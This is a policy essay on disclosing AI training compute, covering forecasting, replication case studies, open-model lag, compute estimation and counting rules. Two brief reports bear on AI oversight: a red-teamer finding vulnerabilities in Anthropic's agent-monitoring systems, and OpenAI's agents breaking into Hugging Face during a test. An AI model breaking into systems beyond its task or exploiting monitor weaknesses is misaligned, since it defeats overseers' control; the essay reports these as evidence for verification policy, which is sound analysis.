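Forecasters try to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. They rarely make decisions themselves, but governments use their work to decide how soon rules need to be ready. Many of their models start from effective compute, which combines the quantity of compute with how well developers use it:

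E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is compute efficiency relative to some starting year. A doubles when better methods let a run reach the same performance with half as much compute. C depends on spending and on how many operations a dollar buys, so a forecaster also needs to know how much developers spend and how long they can keep increasing their spending.

When C is missing, the error spreads to everything else. Suppose benchmark scores suggest that effective compute rose 12-fold in a year. If companies had published totals showing that training compute tripled, efficiency must have improved 4-fold. If compute might have risen anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold, so might efficiency. Now suppose a chip shortage limits next year's growth in compute to 1.5-fold while efficiency continues as before. With the published totals, the forecast is that effective compute will rise 6-fold. Without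 them it is anywhere from 3-fold to 9-fold. (These numbers are also invented.)

Real errors can be larger than this. The factor of 30 that Bachler warned of equals about three years of growth if compute triples annually. An error would not affect the trend if it were the same for every model, but there is no reason to expect that. Forecasters have few firm figures with which to correct their estimates, because Wan and colleagues credited only two companies with disclosing compute, and neither is at the frontier.

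Forecasters can track improvements in training methods without knowing most of the details. A company could report that its current methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, without naming any of them. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check because they would have to train models both ways, and the result depends on which tests the company chose. An auditor could confirm the figure by reviewing the company's own comparison runs in confidence.

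Spending is easier to check, because publicly traded companies publish audited accounts. But those accounts usually combine chips for training with chips for serving customers, so forecasters have to guess the split, along with how much research compute goes to experiments. The amount used for experiments matters in a shortage, because running fewer experiments would probably slow efficiency gains too. The compute breakdown Anthropic published in September 2026 is therefore useful, even though it reveals no methods.

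### Why disclosure is not enough

The EU's experience suggests that disclosure alone does not hold anyone to account. Providers had a legal duty to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv reports that many published little or nothing before the Commission began sending formal requests. In November 2026, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders, saying that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results.

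The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* largely concedes that disclosure alone is not enough. Its "trust but verify" approach combines disclosure with outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and the reporting of harmful incidents. One of its historical examples is tobacco companies, which knew far more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. Requiring them to publish would have achieved little if they could choose what to say and nobody could inspect their research.

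Access can also reveal problems that a developer's written account would miss because the developer doesn't know about them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about.

Disclosure is not enough by itself, but it is useful because it gives others a claim to verify. An employee who knows that a run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP can expose a false declaration only if the company has made one. Confidential disclosure to a regulator is enough if the regulator has the staff to check the claim and the power to punish a false one. If it lacks either, publication is more useful, because journalists, researchers and courts may do some of the checking and enforcement instead.

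The table below gives the least revealing detail that would be enough for each decision, assuming an inspector can see the underlying records.

| User | Decision | Least revealing sufficient detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Whether a model falls under the systemic-risk duties | Whether compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and how the provider counted it |
| California regulator | Whether SB 53 covers a model | Whether compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP |
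| Company building on a model | Whether the model suits a product | Types of data and an outline of how the provider cleaned them |
| Outside evaluator | Whether to believe a low score on a dangerous-capability test | Amount of relevant dual-use data that survived filtering |
| Overseer of internal use | Whether people still control automated AI research | Share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews |
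| Forecaster | How fast to expect capabilities to grow | Rounded yearly figures for compute, spending and overall efficiency gains |

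## Which details have sped up replication

The hazard test is how much time or compute a published detail would save someone else. Past replications give some real numbers. Replication here means building a model of comparable ability, whether or not by the same recipe. The four useful cases are replications of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020; AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes; and o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

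A developer that announces a result may give others proof that the result is possible, a description of the method, or code and weights they can use directly. The amount of each varied a lot across the four cases.

| Original | Public | Missing | Time to replication | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, smallest version of the model | Largest version, dataset, training code, some hyperparameters | 6 months | Compute and unpublished settings |
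| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper describing the model and data | Weights, training software | 7 months for a better model, 23 for the first declared copy | Compute, then expertise |
| AlphaFold 2, December 2020 | Conference talk | Paper, code, weights | About 6 months, at somewhat lower accuracy | Details of the design, chip memory |
| o1, September 2024 | The product, a broad description of the approach | Method, weights, raw reasoning | 4 months for a close rival, 8.5 to catch up | Probably the training method |

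### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a paper and the smallest of four versions, and released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next. But by August 2019, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Students left detailed accounts of two replication projects.

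Connor Leahy was a self-taught undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with a Transformer when he set out to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that the project took about 200 hours, with free use of Google's chips. OpenAI had not published its learning-rate schedule or explained how it joined documents together for training, so he had to guess both. He also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), because OpenAI's did not fit in the chips' memory.

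Leahy's model was far worse than GPT-2, although he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. On three standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better, his *Addendum* reports 44 against GPT-2's 19, 109 against 9, and 202 against 37. He thought his model probably wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. He blamed his training setup and hyperparameters.

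Two master's students at Brown University did much better in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports prediction scores similar to OpenAI's on most datasets, using about $50,000 worth of cloud compute. The students had no experience of language modelling either, and they couldn't get answers from OpenAI. But they built on the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept its hyperparameters almost unchanged.

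Both projects had the same OpenAI paper and enough chips, so Grover's tested code and settings probably explain much of the difference in their results. The evidence is weak because Leahy's data and optimiser also differed. Still, it suggests that hyperparameters can determine whether an inexperienced group succeeds, and that withholding them achieves little once another developer publishes a working set.

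Withholding the dataset achieved even less, because a short description of its source was almost as useful as the data. OpenAI said in the GPT-2 paper that it had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up, and this was enough for the Brown students to build a substitute, OpenWebText. By 2023 the substitute was getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

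Leahy decided not to release his model after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group released theirs. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried group decides for everyone. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated groups could replicate the model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues had found minimal evidence of misuse, so the case shows more about how fast knowledge spreads than about whether the delay prevented harm.

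### GPT-3

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and no student replicated it. The fullest account of its replication is Ben Cottier's study of nine large language models, summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Meta was the first group to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, and its OPT-175B appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

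Meta's project took about 78 days, not 23 months, with a core team of 11. Cottier thinks the cost of compute was the largest obstacle for most groups, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced engineers. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, largely because Meta, training later, had newer chips. Data and algorithmic insights were not serious obstacles, since raw text was cheap and most of the insights became public. We therefore can't infer from this case how long replication takes when a leading developer hides its method.

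DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build one. According to Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, neither laboratory had appreciated how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. He estimates that learning of GPT-3 sped up both by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. The wide interval is reasonable, because a DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that it gave them an extra push.

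Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up replication, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. Most of that publicity came from people who tried the model through OpenAI's paid service and posted the results on Twitter, rather than from the paper's release. A company that wants to sell a model can hardly avoid such publicity.

Published software also sped up replication. OpenAI did not release or explain the programs it had used to train GPT-3 on many chips at once, and Nvidia researchers spent time writing a substitute. Their code, Megatron-LM, became a large part of the software behind OPT-175B and at least three other big models. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which various groups publish tools, smaller models and datasets until others have everything the leader withheld.

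### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In December 2020, DeepMind won a protein-prediction contest by a wide margin and described AlphaFold 2 in a 30-minute talk, but gave no date for releasing a paper or code. A University of Washington group took five ideas from the talk, including an attention mechanism to relate distant parts of a protein and a two-track network that passed information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of distances. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) report trying many ways of combining these ideas. They got the best results after adding a third track of their own, which worked on the protein's three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two.

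Within about six months of the talk, their system, RoseTTAFold, was beating every other public server in a continuous blind test. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* describes it as having "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, but RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware, a different design or DeepMind's heavier use of compute for each prediction might explain the gap. The group was unusually well prepared, having finished second in the contest, and an outline of the method was enough for such an expert laboratory to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2's performance.

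OpenAI revealed even less about o1. It said it had used RL to train the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more RL and more thinking time, but it published no training method and hid the raw reasoning from users. At the time, o1 led the best downloadable model by 20 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science, according to Epoch AI. About four months after o1's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights and training method, which was RL on problems with checkable answers.

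*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a set of benchmarks scaled so that the best model of the period scored 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview. This looks like another replication from proof and a hint, though DeepSeek may already have been working on similar ideas, since by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute when answering.

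### Proof, method and code

These cases suggest that which published details help replication most depends on who receives them. DeepMind and Google gained most from proof that GPT-3 worked, because they had nearly everything else. The University of Washington group needed the outline of a method as well. The Brown students needed code and settings. People who could not train a large model needed weights. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model themselves once weights were available, whereas only about a dozen organisations had built one.

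The common view of totals and recipes does not fully account for the hazard of proving that a result is possible. Cottier quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane as saying that some risk-conscious AI researchers thought the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model, because it showed how much a developer could gain from scale. That lesson consists largely of totals. Someone who knew only that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and that performance improved steadily up to that size, would have known the most important thing about it. Such a total is much less hazardous once everyone has learned the lesson, so this is not an argument for hiding ordinary parameter counts today.

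The three kinds of help are hard to separate further because they usually came together. For example, the talk about AlphaFold 2 both proved that the method worked and described it. The cases are also not a random sample, because groups that try to copy a model and fail rarely write about it, though Leahy did.

### Experiments on data and model design

Experiments can separate the effects of these ingredients more clearly, at least at small scale. In one from September 2026, researchers chose a public model recipe (architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters) and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. For 2019, they used GPT-2's recipe and the OpenWebText dataset. They trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

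At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and switching model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes raised efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so this method can overstate the combined hazard of publishing several improvements.

The result supports treating data recipes with at least as much caution as architectures. Many developers already do. The open releases that Mozilla examined included weights but not the full data recipe. However, 10^19 FLOP is well under a millionth of the compute in a frontier run, and the researchers warn that their result may not hold at that scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with a bigger, messier dataset than with many passes over a small, clean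 one. Many advances in model design also don't save compute directly but stop large runs from failing or let them use more chips, and a small experiment would miss that benefit. The experiment also left out RL and synthetic data, which matter much more now than they did in 2019.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models without certain well-known innovations to see how much of the improvement in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 each could explain. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement at 22,000-fold. Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. Here too the gains overlapped, so all the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would predict.

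Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the rest of the gain to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The second change was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain, of which these two changes together give about 1,300-fold. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

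If this is right, publishing a routine architectural improvement would usually save a rival less than half its compute, while publishing one of the rare scale-dependent ideas could save far more. Publishing a scale-dependent idea would help the richest companies most, because they could use it at the scale where it gives large gains. A developer that tested such an idea only on small models would underestimate the hazard of publishing it.

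Critics reply that the experiments covered only a handful of innovations and left out dozens published by developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These include new ways of arranging experts, compressing the model's memory of earlier text, and predicting several tokens at once. A newer optimiser called Muon may be worth about a factor of two by itself. The researchers answered that they were trying to explain progress up to 2023, which excludes most of these methods. That is a fair defence, but it means the results provide little evidence about the value of what leading companies keep secret now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* nevertheless takes a similar general view, that better data may explain most software progress and a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency.

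### Tacit knowledge and compute

Even a complete paper leaves out tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, such as recognising from a loss curve that something is wrong with the data, or knowing which of twenty settings to check first. Leahy's replication shows how lacking this knowledge can waste computing time. He found what he believed were easily fixed faults in his setup only after the run had used a week of a very large machine's time.

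Cottier tried to put a dollar value on such skill. He estimated that a group with about $2 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 only if it had the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it would have needed only around four people with two years of relevant experience between them. In his example, the stronger team gets 50% utilization and uses half its compute on the final run, while the weaker team gets 30% and uses a fifth. Those two differences give the stronger team about four times as much useful training for the same compute, and cheaper access to chips accounts for the rest of its advantage. The model is very simple, but it shows how money can replace experience, and why published code that prevents failed runs can be as valuable as a new algorithm.

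Outsiders have trouble telling whether a lab's results come from skill or private data. DeepMind's Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, as two open model families released in 2023, but used roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepMind's description of its method doesn't obviously explain this. Some commentators credit unpublished know-how, while others point out that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, copying the published method would not have been enough to match Gopher's efficiency.

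Compute still seems to be the main bottleneck to reaching the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, companies' own techniques and shared progress mattered much more, because they greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level. The frontier figure calls for some caution because outsiders have to estimate the compute of most leading models, and the companies with the most chips may also have the best methods.

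Anthropic recently spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Yet six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook it on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. One reason is that matching a level of performance takes much less compute than reaching it first. A leader's methods for saving compute are therefore probably its most valuable secrets to followers.

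### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now trail the best closed models by a few months. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. At any given time, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the lag at about three months on general benchmarks. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag is shrinking, with open models taking about half as long to catch up in each new era of language models as in the one before.

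These figures probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Developers can train a model for tasks that resemble a public benchmark. One open model scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own work. Companies also hold finished models back for testing. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If a closed developer waits four months to release a model and an open developer releases one as soon as it is ready, a four-month lag between the releases means the open developer is eight months behind.

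A short lag shows that secrecy can't keep a capability exclusive for long, but secrecy may still delay other developers. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody has measured how long the lag would be if leaders published everything. Open developers also catch up partly because they publish many of their methods and learn from one another, so a short lag isn't due only to weak secrecy.

Publishing a training recipe may save other developers little time. Pretraining a leading model can take more than 100 days, so a developer that received the complete recipe on release day and copied it exactly could still finish more than three months later. Open models arrive about that soon anyway, so their developers can't be waiting for recipes. They must be working on similar ideas in parallel, finding cheaper ways to reach the same level, or using distillation, which means training on the outputs of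 a stronger model. Distillation requires access to the model but no training details, so hiding the recipe doesn't prevent it.

The effect on cost could be much larger than the effect on timing. A recipe that halved the compute needed for a given level of performance might bring the next open model forward by only a few weeks, but it would let a developer with half as many chips reach that level. Published estimates of the lag track only the best open model at any time, so they would barely change.

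## Training compute, token, parameter and cluster figures

Token counts, parameter counts and cluster size (the number of linked chips used in a training run) are commonly considered safe to publish, and mostly are, because they show others how much text and hardware they would need but not how to use them well. Training compute is a harder case because, although the total doesn't show others how to use compute well either, an unexpectedly low figure can change what they think is possible.

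### How outsiders estimate training compute

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission writes the hardware method as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the utilization. A developer has all four in its records. An outsider has to guess some of them, and the errors multiply.

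Suppose an outsider believes that a run used 20,000 to 40,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% utilization, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The lowest values give 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 2 × 10^26, nearly seven times as much. Many chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so if the outsider doesn't know which the run used, the highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest.

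Utilization is probably the easiest of these to guess. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models. The type of chip is harder to guess. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found no indication of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used several makes of chip, and neither says which it used to train which model.

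The other standard method multiplies 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used it to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, though neither number came from Anthropic. Nesov worked back from the cost of running the models to about 650 billion active parameters, and assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion in all. That gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

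When outsiders can't guess a model's size or the hardware used to train it, they can still estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, but this tends to overestimate the compute of an efficient developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, anyone who applied last year's relation between scores and compute to a new model would overestimate its compute about sixfold.

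### Anthropic's 10^26 statement

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The article also included the company's pretraining loss curve. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same point about compute online and added that some of the models had taken much less.

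In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov then revised the Opus 4 estimate to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. Training compute is then 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the first figure. If the Opus 4 models were under Anthropic's limit, as Nesov thinks likely, the first estimate was at least three times too high.

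Kaplan and McCandlish didn't say which models were under the limit. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably were, and Opus 5 possibly was. The wording is consistent with a higher figure for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. So outsiders still have no upper limit for the models a regulator would most want to ask about.

The statement still matters for regulators because California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run passing that threshold, even without limiting the speed of its own research. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that because the rules relied on the threshold alone, they did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

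Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than theirs. A company has commercial reasons to call itself efficient, but few to ask for rules it expects to affect it most.

A lower threshold would also catch many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That many is manageable if passing the threshold only leads to a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute this way, to identify models that might be risky, and then using evaluations to determine what precautions they need.

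Every leading developer knows its own compute and can test Claude, so it can use a single published compute figure to estimate how far its methods lag behind Anthropic's. A company that had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a weaker model would now know that its problem was efficiency, and might move researchers from building clusters to improving its data or its RL. McCandlish admitted that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively. But rivals would have preferred to learn which methods to use, and they could not infer that from the figure.

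### The case for publishing compute for every model

Three days later Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data, a research website, argued that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of every model. They reasoned that AI progress comes from compute and know-how. Growth in compute depends on a few chip factories, electricity grids and planning permission, which can take years to expand or obtain, while know-how has no such limits. If most progress has come from compute, it may slow when chips or power run short, but if most has come from know-how, it could continue at full speed and leave governments little time to react.

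They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. To judge how far growth could go, people needed to know whether it came from longer working hours, which have an obvious limit, or from better machines.

Outside estimates can't settle how much compute went into leading models. Ritchie notes that half of the models in the standard dataset, including nearly every leading model of the past year, have no compute estimate. Companies already have the numbers because regulators ask for them, and could publish them immediately. That makes compute easier to disclose than, for example, safety incidents, which need a reporting system first.

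Errors in compute estimates are large enough to mislead forecasters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the estimates for the newest models are four times too high and those for the oldest are right, the true rate over six years is about fourfold a year. Forecasters would then credit compute with progress that came from better methods.

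This is a good argument for publishing compute, but totals for final runs alone would not answer the question. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor by shifting effort to RL and similar methods, which could replace about nine-tenths of the pretraining. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and some of that paid for the experiments that made the new methods work. A forecaster who saw only the totals for the two models would miss this spending and might conclude that OpenAI no longer needed more compute.

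Forecasters therefore need a company's total research compute as well as the figure for each model. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition covering all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable, so that an agreement could limit the total. They would rather count too much than too little, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work to avoid the limit.

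### The case against

The main safety objection to publishing these figures is that others could learn from a low one that they can afford to train a frontier model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. About 32,000 chips could finish it in three months. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $200 million, which many companies and most rich countries could pay.

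If a dangerous model needs only 32,000 chips, inspectors have far more sites to watch, which is a problem for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters. The commenter backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers could safely publish their algorithmic progress because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a similar arrangement, in which the public sees nearly all research, including code, while the weights and much of the training data stay inside the data centres. Another commenter in the same thread as backslashN concluded that secret projects are easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

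Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, a copy would still need 10^26 FLOP. That is only partly reassuring, because the 32,000-chip run mentioned earlier used the same amount, and the requirement will presumably keep falling.

The low figure also understates the resources needed to reach the frontier. A newcomer that used 10^26 FLOP would not get a Claude model, because it would lack Anthropic's methods and the experiments behind them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

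Keeping the figure secret would not make the monitoring plans work. A government negotiating an agreement needs to know before it signs that small clusters are enough. A government that intends to cheat probably has developers who could find this out from their own runs. The disclosure seems to have helped the planners more than the cheats, though its effect on races between companies is a separate question. The less compute a dangerous model takes, the riskier it is to publish methods on the assumption that only a few well-watched companies can use them.

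### What the number includes

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on RL and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating synthetic text. It spends another 5 × 10^25 on experiments that it throws away. The model also learns by distillation from a larger "teacher" model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train. (These numbers are invented.) The developer could truthfully report any of these totals:

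- 6 × 10^25 for pretraining alone
- 8 × 10^25 with RL
- 9.5 × 10^25 with synthetic data as well
- 1.45 × 10^26 with the failed experiments
- 3.45 × 10^26 with the teacher

The model is under a 10^26 threshold by the first three counts and over it by the last two. McCandlish confirmed when asked that Anthropic's figure includes RL, but neither co-founder made clear how the other items were counted.

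These items are sometimes large. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used to make up 90–99% of the total, so counting the rest made little difference. But generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though phi-4 is an extreme case. Distillation can matter even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining and later training but not synthetic data generation, so even a perfect estimate there could differ from a company's own figure.

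The Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of the large AI companies, both try to standardise the count.

| Item | EU guidelines | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers | Count equally | Count equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
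| Synthetic data that isn't public | Count, including rejected samples | No rule |
| Training the teacher model | Leave out | No rule |
| Training reward models, which score answers during RL | Leave out | No rule |
| Separately trained models combined into one | Count all of them | Count all of them if the developer trains the result further |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% | Shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% |

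The two sets of rules agree on the easy items. The important difference is in how they treat synthetic data. Under the EU's strict rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for generating all 100. The EU is more lenient about teacher models, whose training compute doesn't count toward the student's total. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell a small student with a modest official total. The European Commission has some reason for this rule, since one teacher may have many students and its compute would otherwise be counted many times. But a reader who sees only the student's total will underestimate the compute needed to produce it.

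The 30% margin is reasonable for forecasting but a problem near a regulatory threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so published figures wouldn't be comparable. This is a reason to publish the counting rule with each figure, and preferably a breakdown into pretraining, RL and synthetic data. The breakdown would reveal more than the total, because the share of compute a developer uses for RL is already part of its training recipe.

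Even a complete count of operations is an imperfect measure of training, because some operations are more useful than others. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training for o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, which was probably its starting point. With this training and longer thinking time, the score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48% to 77%, whereas spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

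### Tokens

A rival learns little from a token total alone. Developers with a good web crawl can collect tens of trillions of tokens, and they differ in which ones they keep. A rival might infer from a surprisingly small total that a developer had found better data, but not where it found that data. Several open developers publish their totals without obvious harm.

The total token count is more useful to a regulator checking a compute figure and to a forecaster estimating when developers will run out of text. Both need to know whether the developer counted repeated passes over the same text. One model in the Commission's worked examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so it processed about 10 trillion. The compute formula uses the 10 trillion figure, while 61 billion is the amount of text the developer collected.

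Outsiders estimate token counts less accurately than any of the other totals. A cluster's power draw and a model's running cost are evidence of their size, but there is no comparable evidence for the length of the training text. Most estimates assume a ratio of tokens to parameters, and Nesov halved that ratio based on one sentence from Anthropic.

### Parameters

Parameter counts are mainly useful for estimating what a model costs to run. The active count determines most of the computation for each token, and the total count determines how much memory the chips need. A rival could use these counts to work out a competitor's profit margin, which is commercially sensitive but hardly a safety matter. The rival could also copy the model's size and save a few test runs.

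Outsiders can estimate a model's total parameter count from the hardware, because developers usually choose a model that fits on one group of closely linked chips. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* noted that the racks OpenAI probably uses have 14 to 20 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 7 trillion parameters would fill half of the smaller rack and leave the rest for users' conversations. At half a byte per parameter, the model could be twice as large. The commenter guessed that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters.

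The number of active parameters is less certain. GPT-4 reportedly used about one in 8 of its parameters for each token, while the open model Kimi K2 uses about one in 30. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 1.25 trillion active at the first ratio and about 330 billion at the second, so an estimate of its training compute would change by the same factor of nearly four.

For regulators and forecasters, parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and one with 600 million that took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model needed more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the larger model. A regulator should ask for the number of active parameters to check a developer's compute calculation, but would learn little about risk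 from it.

### Clusters

The largest clusters are public knowledge. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and during that time its owner has to apply for permits, arrange a power supply and put up buildings that satellites can photograph, so rivals can see the plans more than a year ahead. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known site, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

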